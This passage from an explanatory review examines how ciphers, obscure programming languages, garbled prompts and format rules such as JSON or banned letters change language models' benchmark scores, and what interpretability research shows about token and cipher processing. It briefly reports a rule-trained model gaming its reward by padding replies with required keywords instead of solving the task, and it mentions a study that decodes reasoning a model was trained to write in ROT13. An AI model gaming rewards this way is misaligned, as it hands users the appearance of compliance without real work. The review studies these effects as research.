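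The trial also used obscure languages, to stop people from looking up the answers in Google Translate. Models know less about such languages, so respelling takes away less knowledge they could use. If respelling lowers scores by about 6 points in general, it can explain much of a drop of 9 or 13 points but very little of the 59-point drop on Japanese and Finnish, so most of the drop for well-known languages must have another cause.

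### Logic puzzles with detours

Researchers from the group that produced the disguised trivia questions applied a similar idea to four types of logic puzzle in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions. The table gives an example of each type and GPT-5's accuracy on that type when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Task | Original | Rewritten | GPT-5 |
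|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | Humans are mammals | It's false that if something isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal | 98% → 56% |
| Family relations | A is B's brother | A is the husband of B's sister-in-law | 52% → 46% |
| Number series | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 77% → 60% |
| Directions | 5 km north, 3 km east | 6 km north, 4 east, 6 south, 3 east, 4 west, 5 north | 64% → 44% |

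Borah and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on surface patterns instead of genuine understanding. The examples don't justify such a strong conclusion, because most of the rewritten questions are plainly harder. The rewritten walk, for example, ends at the same point but has six legs instead of two, so even someone who understands the question perfectly has more chances to make a mistake.

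Some of the rewritten statements don't mean the same thing as the originals. The husband of B's sister-in-law may be B's brother, but he may also be the husband of B's wife's sister. The rewritten statement about mammals also implies that something isn't an animal, because an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. This addition is harmless in practice, but it means the two statements aren't logically equivalent. Two human annotators compared every pair of questions and agreed closely with each other, but they could have made the same mistake.

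The number series have the strangest disguises. The simplest replaces numbers with planets, using a fixed table. A solver needs that table, because counting the planets from the Sun would give the wrong numbers (2, 4, 5, 6). Another adds up the codes of the letters in each planet's name, so Mars becomes 403. The strongest replaces each element with its MD5 hash, a random-looking string of 32 characters. The number can't practically be calculated from the hash, so a solver without the table has to hash likely numbers until one matches, or recognise the hash. Hashes of small numbers appear all over the web, so a model may well have memorised them and could solve the series by recall, which the benchmark is supposed to exclude.

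In one published failure, GPT-5 decoded the hashes correctly, found the pattern and worked out that the missing number was 31. It then answered 141, the number that would follow the last one in the series. The encoding may have distracted it, but it evidently understood the problem.

Two human evaluators scored up to 99% on average on both the original and the rewritten questions, which shows that people can solve both versions, but not that both take the same effort. OpenAI's o1, for example, used many more tokens on rare ciphers than on common ones, even when it was almost equally accurate on both.

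The size of a drop also depends on the score on the original questions. When Borah and colleagues asked GPT-5 to think step by step, its drop on formal logic shrank from 42 points to 21, mostly because its score on the original questions fell from 98% to 82%. Its score on the rewritten questions rose only from 56% to 61%.

### The same program in an obscure language

Programming problems seem ideal for this kind of test because the same problem can be solved in many languages. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers mostly invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands. Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic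 functions, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. All five can in principle compute anything that Python can. But on the code-sharing site GitHub, almost 685,000 projects are labelled Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 when it could run its program, see the errors and try again up to five times. All nine were among the 20 easiest problems. No model solved any of the other 60 in any esoteric language, including a Caesar cipher program in the second-easiest group. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

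The kind of error depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote a valid program, and its most common error was a program that ran but gave the wrong output. In the three rarer languages, errors stopped 70–100% of its attempts from running. In Whitespace, every visible character is a mistake, yet models kept writing English introductions and code markers even after being told explicitly to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokens could represent a correct Whitespace program, so missing tokens do not explain the failures.

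These failures are weak evidence about whether the models understand the algorithms, because the best models had solved the same problems in Python. They have the algorithmic skill but lack the skill of writing in that language, just as a model can know the capital of France but be unable to read ROT12.

Changing the language also makes a problem much harder, because the solution needs many more steps. A Python program can add two numbers in one line. Brainfuck reads one character at a time and can only raise or lower a value by one, so the program has to build each number from its digits, add the numbers in a loop and turn the result back into digits.

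Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, but think models score low mainly because they have seen so little of them. They argue that difficulty alone shouldn't reduce scores to almost nothing, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. This argument is rather weak, because finding a clever proof and keeping track of hundreds of tiny commands are difficult in different ways. They admit that proving their explanation would require a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

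A human comparison would help too. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and the software that runs the programs, so a person can do the tasks, but we don't know how long this took or how an ordinary programmer would do. The models were also limited to 32,000 tokens per reply, which may be tight for a model that reasons at length. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so current models may score higher.

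### Familiar languages made unknown

The codebreaking test in *Rashid*, in which GPT-5.1 mistook ciphered Hindi and French for English, was a preliminary check. The study mainly tested how well a model can learn a new language from materials in its prompt. This is hard to study with very rare languages, which have few dictionaries, test sets or speakers to judge the results. A ciphered version of a major language looks just as unfamiliar, but researchers can decode the model's output and evaluate it with the usual tools.

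The study uses ten languages and gives each ciphered version an invented name. Spanish becomes Serra, which the prompt describes as a newly discovered Romance language. "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") becomes "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó". The prompt can also include word meanings, three sample translations, grammatical information about each word and a short description of the word order.

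These materials helped GPT-5.1 understand the new languages. On a sample from five of these languages, the overlap score of its translations into English rose from 26 without the materials to 42 with all of them, compared with 61 for the plain languages. Its translations from English were hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. On a stricter measure, which counts errors by severity, 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those into the ciphered languages received the worst possible score.

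*Rashid* also includes multiple-choice questions in the ciphered languages. GPT-5.1 did better when it translated a question into English before answering than when it answered directly with the same materials. Shi and colleagues found a similar result with questions in emoji code.

The altered version is harder here because reading a Spanish news article requires knowing Spanish, whereas a linguistics puzzle is supposed to be solvable without knowing the language. Even a fluent Spanish speaker would be lost in Serra. The gap between 42 and 61 therefore shows how much of a model's knowledge of a language a few pages of notes can't replace, and is not a sign of shallow reasoning.

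The cipher may also make Turkish harder to learn. *Rashid* shuffles vowels separately from consonants but doesn't keep similar vowels together, and acknowledges that this can disrupt patterns such as the Turkish suffix's. The suffix would still depend on the vowel before it, but a learner could no longer tell why from the letters and would have to memorise the combinations one by one. Khouja and colleagues avoided this problem by moving vowels in pairs.

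### Solving the remembered problem

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, found that success on a disguised problem can be evidence against reasoning, although all these tests treat it as evidence of reasoning. They took 20 old programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and 20 new ones from March 2025, after the release of the five models they tested. They damaged the text by adding typing errors, deleting random words or cutting off the end. Each method had ten levels, from light to extreme.

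Damage of this kind destroys information, so an extremely garbled problem should be impossible to solve. Four researchers who looked at examples judged that they couldn't understand any programming problem above level 0.5. Yet above level 0.7, the models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts, and the new ones in none of another 900.

The old problems were also easier for the models. With undamaged prompts, average accuracy was about 61% on the old set and 33% on the new one. But if difficulty were the only difference, we would expect about 65 solutions to the garbled new problems instead of zero. The obvious explanation is that the models had seen the old problems in training. One prompt contained only "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models correctly wrote a program to reverse the digits of an integer. The prompt doesn't mention reversing, but a well-known LeetCode problem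 begins this way.

Some successes on damaged text are legitimate. In the same test on 20 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, one problem was cut off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)". Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered "even". A good student could also have guessed that the question was whether the function is even or odd, and worked out the answer from the formula.

To test whether models were correcting errors or remembering, Sendyka and colleagues wrote new problems that resemble famous ones. A well-known LeetCode problem asks for the median (the middle value) of two sorted lists combined. Their version doesn't say that the lists are sorted and asks for "the medians of two lists", so the correct program returns two numbers. All five models solved the famous problem instead. The failure is striking, though a charitable reader might also have taken the odd wording for a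 mistake.

Their other example has a better control. It uses much of the same vocabulary but asks which of two lists is longer, and all five models solved it when the text was intact. When the text was garbled, three models answered the famous median problem instead, and two wrote unrelated programs. We can't tell whether a careful reader could have recovered the real question, but none of the models responded that the text was unreadable.

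Recall could also raise scores on the respelled linguistics puzzles, because a model might recognise a puzzle from its English parts, which stay the same. It would usually still have to convert the remembered answer into the new spelling, but about 14% of the answers are numbers, which respelling doesn't change. The unpublished puzzles from 2025 avoid this problem, at least for models trained before they appeared.

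Sendyka and colleagues recommend publishing benchmarks with similar problems that can't be solved. A model that gives the expected answer to one of those must have remembered it or guessed. They also suggest measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the damage increases, because a damage level of about 0.7 was needed to halve the models' accuracy on the old problems and only 0.3 on the new ones. With only three sets of problems to compare, they couldn't rule out other explanations or test whether this measure can detect that a model has seen a benchmark in training.

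## Answers that must obey unusual rules of form

A tester can also ask the question in plain English but make the answer difficult to write. Anyone who knows the capital of France can easily name it, but this is harder if the reply may not contain the letter a. A format constraint like this adds work unrelated to geography, and the kind of work depends on the rule.

| Constraint | Example | Extra work |
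|---|---|---|
| Data structure | Reply in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data | Getting brackets, quotation marks and field names right |
| Forbidden letter or word | Don't use the letter a | Checking spelling and finding another wording |
| Counts and initials | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Planning ahead and keeping track |
| Code | Answer in base64, like Carlini's question about Washington | Encoding every character correctly |

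*All Code, No Thought* found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason worse when they have to write in it.

### Naming Paris without the letter a

Since a model writes token by token and can't revise what it has written, a rule can worsen its answer by excluding the correct wording it was most likely to use. A rule can also require information about letters, which tokens hide, or leave no room for written reasoning before the answer.

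Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of France without using the letter "a". If only "Paris" counts, the task is impossible, and we learn nothing about the model when it fails. If nicknames also count, the model could answer "the City of Light", but the task is still hard, and a model that knows the capital might fail because it doesn't think of the nickname.

Developers can enforce some rules with software, a method called constrained decoding, instead of relying on the model to follow them. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

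Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would answer "Paris" with a probability of 90%, "Lyon" with 4% and "the City of Light" with 2%, and that the other 4% goes to wrong answers without an a. Removing "Paris" leaves 10%, so the software multiplies everything else by ten. The model now names Lyon 40% of the time and the City of Light 20% of the time. Its most likely answer obeys the rule and is wrong, and its chance of being right has fallen from 92% to 20%. (If the prompt also mentioned the rule, the model would probably favour the nickname more from the start.)

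This seems to contradict a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, that enforcing a rule can't hurt if the correct answer satisfies it. For a correct answer Y of T tokens, they show that

P(Y with the rule enforced) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability, at step t, of the tokens that the rule allows. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can only raise the probability of Y or leave it alone. In the example, Z is 0.1 at the first step, and "the City of Light" does rise from 2% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls anyway because the proof considers a single correct wording, and the rule has removed a much likelier one. The proof also assumes that the prompt and any written reasoning stay the same, so it doesn't cover rules that change how the model reasons. If the rule excludes every correct answer, the chance of success is zero.

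### The dispute over JSON

JSON is probably the most common format constraint in practice, because software can read the answer without searching through prose. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether requiring it makes models worse at reasoning. They used school mathematics problems, puzzles about people swapping objects, and a task called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format that the prompt requested, in "JSON mode" (a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON), or in prose that they then converted into the required format.

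Reasoning scores generally fell as the restrictions became stricter, while converting a finished answer cost almost nothing. On the mathematics problems, requesting JSON did little harm to most models until the prompt also specified the fields:

| Model | Prose | JSON | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 75% | 49% |
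| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 65% | 49% |

The biggest drop, Claude 3 Haiku's, probably has little to do with reasoning. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of its JSON replies to these problems had errors that made them unreadable to a program, which is close to the 63 points it lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no such errors, so its drop needs another explanation. On Last Letter, all its JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning, so it had to answer without the help of written reasoning.

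Answering in JSON sometimes raised scores on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode when it had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

Kurt responded in *Say What You Mean*, a blog post for .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output and so has a commercial interest in the result. Some of his criticisms are easy to check and clearly correct. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. He also objected to the use of a second AI model to extract answers from the replies. When he rescored one set of recorded replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the AI model and 61% with a more flexible pattern that accepted answers like "e-S-S-E".

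Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing the structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on mathematics, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on the swapping puzzles. These gains are too small to show that structure helps, and he gives no margins of error. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain there amounts to six questions. His rule for that task also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which excludes some wrong answers.

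Moreover, the 73% on Last Letter came from a prompt that already asked for JSON. Kurt compared enforced JSON with requested JSON, whereas Tam and colleagues mostly compared JSON with prose. These results don't contradict each other, because requesting a format could lower scores even if enforcing it does no further harm.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it with software. They gave six freely downloadable models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON or one of three other formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Bad formatting doesn't explain much of the loss, because correct answers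 in broken formats still received credit when the researchers could extract them.

The formatted replies were usually shorter, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed a lot in either direction, which suggests that the format request changed the models' written reasoning. Letting a model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

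Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored slightly higher on average when asked for a format. But when software enforced XML, another format for labelling data, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points from 89%, as it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with enforced JSON, which Lee and colleagues think its training had favoured. If they are right, its skill at structured output does not carry over reliably to other formats.

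Results from other experiments differ on how enforcing a format affects accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven downloadable models and found that enforcement consistently matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from rules about the answer's content, such as requiring four letters on Last Letter, rather than the format itself. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, requesting JSON had a small, sometimes positive effect, while enforcing it lowered scores on the same task by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

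Very small models can lose even more accuracy. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid JSON whether or not software enforced the structure, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's duration. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

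Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out such losses. The same calendar entry can be written with different spacing or field order, and software that permits only one version may block the one the model would have completed correctly.

Tam and colleagues were right that requiring a format can lower reasoning scores, though their poor prompts and the unreadable replies exaggerated the effect. Kurt was right that enforcing a format is often harmless, but his "clear no" to whether it hurts performance was too strong. The most useful result for measuring a model's knowledge is that scores mostly recover when the model reasons freely before formatting its answer. The lower scores are then a performance failure in Firestone's sense, because the model still has the skill.

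### Forbidden letters and words

Models read tokens rather than letters, but they can pick up some spelling indirectly, so a ban on a letter may be less hard for them than it sounds. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that English limits which letters can follow one another, so the earlier part of a word gives clues about the letters in the next token.

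Small models used to ignore bans on particular letters. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), Mistral-7B had to follow instructions such as explaining how to tie a tie without using the letter "i". When no software enforced the ban, it used the banned letter in all ten published examples. With one enforcement method, it wrote steps that avoid the letter but keep repeating the instruction to make another loop, and it is doubtful that anyone could tie a tie by following them.

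More recent models can be very good at avoiding forbidden letters and still do badly at the task. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, in 39 configurations, on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. In each puzzle, the player has to find words of at least four letters that use only seven given letters and include a particular one. None of the models' final lists contained a letter outside the seven.

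The models had much more trouble finding the words. In their best configurations, GPT-5-mini found 68% of the accepted words, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 57% and the largest Qwen3 model found 23%. Between 83% and 91% of human players found "data", "loll" and "acai", sometimes with hints, but 94–98% of the model configurations missed them.

All these models can surely use the word "data", so omitting a word is poor evidence that a model doesn't know it. Tuck and Verma suggest that models rely too much on what looks plausible and overlook words with unusual spellings. GPT-4 made a similar error when it decoded "chanted" as "changed", but there it replaced the unlikely word instead of leaving it out.

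Models told to avoid certain words may still use related forms of them. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain obvious clues. With written reasoning, gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 97.4% of cases when the prompt listed the forbidden words. All its violations used related forms of those words rather than the exact words.

Written reasoning doesn't help with every rule. According to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), Qwen3 models of five sizes consistently got worse at avoiding commas and capital letters when they reasoned first. A single comma anywhere in an answer breaks a ban on commas. Reasoning didn't cause this problem when the answer needed a certain number of words, a rule that planning can help a model follow.

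The rewritten text may also lose some of the original's meaning. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) used language models to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* while avoiding particular letters. When the letter "a" was banned, the "advantages that you've had" became "the benefits you got", which means nearly the same thing. But similarity to the original fell steadily as the banned letters made up a larger share of the original text.

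Even a ban on commas can make a model leave out facts that it knows. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models for explanations and advice, with rules such as no commas or no "the". The models nearly always obeyed, but a judging model rated their answers 17–48% less comprehensive. In a smaller sample from three of the models, only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers also appeared in the restricted ones. (Two unrestricted answers would also differ in which facts they mention, so the rule isn't responsible for the whole difference.)

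The missing facts were mostly still available. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were about half the normal length when it had to avoid commas from the start, but they stayed at full length when it answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a shorter answer when they see the rule, although they can write a long one. A tester who counts the facts in a restricted answer would underestimate what such a model knows.

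### Obeying the rule and getting the answer right

The best-known tests of format constraints measure only whether the model follows them. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 types of rule that short programs can check, and by 2025 many models scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had become good at those particular rules, so their paper *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new ones. Its 300 prompts include rules such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or writing every nth word in French. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

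Scores have risen a lot since then. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. This is progress on the benchmark's 58 rules, but weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar ones. The rules have been public since July 2025, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

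An IFBench score also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with rewards for obeying rules, then had GPT-4.1 judge how well the replies answered the original request. The models got better at following the rules, but GPT-4.1 rated their replies lower. One model was asked to work out the best price for a flower shop's plants while using words such as "shoulder" and "interview". Instead of solving the problem, it filled its reply with the required words, repeated in bold.

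They tried to fix this by also rewarding good answers, which restored most of the lost answer quality but removed most of the improvement on unfamiliar rules. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, had dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 under the original training, and with the new reward it was 31.6. The IFBench score had risen from 25.5 to 44.6 when only obedience was rewarded, but with the new reward it was only 30.

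Some benchmarks check content. *LIFT* (2026) mentions InFoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of them about content. *KCIF* (2024) separates errors of knowledge from errors in following instructions. Scores on *KCIF* fell by about 20% on average when models had to give the text of a multiple-choice answer instead of its letter. Some models kept giving the letter, and a test that records only right and wrong answers would count that as a lack of knowledge.

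More recent models can also lose accuracy when they have to obey extra rules. In *SciMIF* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B generally answered science questions more accurately without the extra rules. Such a comparison can't always show whether the model was distracted or the rule made the question harder.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, made sure that a correct answer could satisfy every rule they added. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and extracted rules that its answer already satisfied, such as its length or a word it contained. They then asked the question again with five such rules added, so the model could have passed by repeating its earlier answer.

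Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got 91.4% of these questions right on average, and 85.0% of those that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8% of its correct answers on programming problems, although it had scored 90.9% on IFEval. When the rules only required certain keywords in solutions to mathematics problems, eight models followed them more than 94% of the time on average but solved just 84% of the problems. Most of these failures would not have shown up in a benchmark that measured only whether models followed the rules.

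The rules don't explain all of this loss, because a model may also fail a question it previously answered correctly if the wording changes. Qi and colleagues lengthened mathematics questions without adding any rules and tested six models on them. The models kept about 95% of their correct answers, compared with 89% when the questions included the five rules. The drop from longer wording is therefore about half as large as the drop with the rules, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

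## What the inside of a model shows

Two models could both answer the ROT13 question about France with "Cnevf" in different ways. One might turn "Senapr" into the same internal state as "France" and then recall the capital as usual. It could then probably answer most of the questions about France in ROT13 that it can answer in English. The other might have seen this question in ROT13 and memorized the letters that come next. Their replies are identical, so telling them apart on this question alone requires looking at what happens inside each model between question and reply.

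### Features, probes and layers read as words

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small model, has 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP processes each token separately. Each layer updates every token's list of numbers, and researchers with access to the model can record these lists after any layer.

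A list of 4,096 numbers, like those inside Llama 2 7B, can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that corresponds to one kind of content, such as Hebrew text. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more active the feature is.

A *linear probe* looks for a direction that matches a property the researcher has chosen. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the property as present if the total is positive. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones. A third method, the *logit lens*, compares the arrow with those of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and picks the closest, which gives a rough reading of an intermediate layer as a word.

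All three methods find only correlations, so they can detect information that doesn't affect what the model does. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the numbers inside the model and see whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, for example, they copy numbers from one run of the model into another.

### The letters inside a token

A model that reads tokens can shift letters only if it has some access to the tokens' spelling. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB looked for this information in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect tokens that begin with it. Choosing the letter whose probe direction was closest to a token's embedding gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens. When prompted to name the first letter, GPT-J answered correctly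 for 96.7%.

Because the two scores are so similar, MW and JB tested whether GPT-J uses the same directions. They removed from each embedding the part along its first letter's direction. GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of tokens, and half of its errors gave the second letter. They conclude that GPT-J does use these directions in some way, but not as simple yes-or-no detectors. However, the removal did not erase every trace of the first letter. Most embeddings point slightly away from all the wrong letters, so the right letter's direction was still the closest in about three quarters of cases.

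A model can have information about a word's letters without being able to use it for every task. GPT-J could often spell a word, but when asked whether the word contained a particular letter, it tended to answer yes whether or not it did. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B words as separate letters, its accuracy at counting letters rose only from 66.5% to 73.5%. Separating the letters should have removed the problem if it were simply that tokens hide the spelling.

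### Putting a broken word back together

Encoded text usually splits into unusual tokens, so a model may need to recover words from odd pieces to read it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts" and applied a version of the logit lens to the last piece. In Llama 2 7B, the closest vocabulary entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases by layer 15. When the word contained a typo, this happened about 40% of the time.

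Many longer words have no token of their own, so the logit lens can't find them. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the model's internal state at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. At the best layer, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, though about 23% of the words didn't come out at any layer. This is better evidence than a match with a vocabulary entry, because the model could use the state as a word.

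Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how a model combines the pieces of a split word. They compared pairs of split words that share a piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama 2 7B rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly, as measured by how closely the final piece's state near the end of the network matched the unsplit word's. When they copied the output of one early attention layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model ended up with a state close to that of "poor".

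Across 6,409 such pairs, this one change closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a successful one. The same kind of change had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so early attention does more than pass along whatever word came before. The MLP then combines information from the first piece with the second. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested.

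A failed reconstruction can change how the model continues the text. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted words like "technology", as it did after the unsplit word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

A probe on the early layers predicted which words the model would rebuild. Given one success and one failure, it ranked the success higher 94% of the time, or 97% for words in ordinary sentences. Busigin and Pinter used only the best and worst fifths, which makes the task easier. Such a probe could check comprehension without questioning the model, whose answers can be misleading. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated 92% of oddly split words but could hardly distinguish them from real misspellings.

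These experiments show that a model can recover a word split into odd tokens, but recovering a word from a cipher is harder. The pieces of "cats" still spell "cats" when joined, whereas joining the pieces of "Senapr", which is "France" in ROT13, doesn't reveal the original word. If a single typo cuts the recovery rate in half, a cipher that changes every letter must require something more. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* provides the most direct evidence on ciphers. A model trained to reason in ROT13 still had English words in its middle-to-late layers, although training it on English reasoning converted to ROT13 may have encouraged this.

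### Recognising base64

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found features for base64 in 2023, in a tiny model with a single layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wanted to break the model's activity into parts that people could interpret. Individual neurons were a poor choice, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity x as

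x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. The training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time.

One feature responded to base64 when there were 512 features, and three did when there were 4,096. The first of the three responded mainly to letters in base64 and the second to digits. The digit feature predicted that another digit was unlikely to follow, because the tokenizer would have joined two digits into one token. The researchers worked out the third from its strong response to `ICAgICAg`, which decodes to six spaces. It responded more to base64 that encodes ordinary text than to base64 that encodes other data.

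Switching one of these features off made the model worse at predicting the relevant text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce that kind of text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar base64 feature.

None of this shows that the model could read base64. A person can recognise Hungarian without understanding it, and base64 that encodes English is easy to recognise. In the standard codes for English characters, the first bit is always 0, so the first of every four base64 characters comes from the first half of the table, A to Z or a to f. The third feature could rely on such patterns without decoding anything. A tester who found a base64 feature in a larger model would know that the model had identified the format, but not whether it had decoded the text.

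### One concept in several languages

Translation provides much better evidence that inputs that look different can lead to the same internal state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They grouped the features involved by meaning. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

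They then changed parts of the computation separately:

- Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small".
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".
- Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer.

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese, and the model answered in the right language. This is causal evidence that the languages share part of the computation. However, the "synonym" features had to be about four times as active as normal to change the answer, which is well outside the model's usual range.

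The same method works on facts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered Sacramento. Researchers could run a similar test with ciphers by asking for the capital of France in ROT13 and replacing the "France" features with "Finland" ones taken from an English prompt. If the model answered "Uryfvaxv", ROT13 for Helsinki, it would be recalling the capital from the same representation in ROT13 and in plain English.

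Lindsey and colleagues tested how general the sharing is by comparing the features active in whole paragraphs and in their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features were still more directly connected to output in English than in other languages.

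Their method has serious limits. It studies a more interpretable stand-in for the model, which reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens more than others. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes.

The sharing doesn't seem to depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixes of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated. This is weaker evidence about ciphers, though, because training data contains vast amounts of French and Chinese and very little ROT12.

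Models can also fail to recall facts that are shared across languages. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that required combining several facts and that models could answer in English but not in some other languages. It traced the failures to attention that didn't bring the right information to the part of the model that holds the fact. Retraining only the attention components responsible improved the answers considerably, which suggests that the models held many of the facts but couldn't access them.

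### Reading Byzantine musical notation

Some models, including Claude and GPT-4o, can read English written in the symbols of Byzantine church music (Erziev 2025, *À la recherche du sens perdu*). In Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, these symbols start at 118784. The letter "a" is number 97, so adding 118784 turns it into symbol 118881.

The blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on six messages at each of many Unicode shifts. The model had to work out the shift itself, without written reasoning. It did well with small shifts and gradually worse with larger ones, but it was nearly perfect at a shift of 118784. Hardly anyone can have written English this way, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the result.

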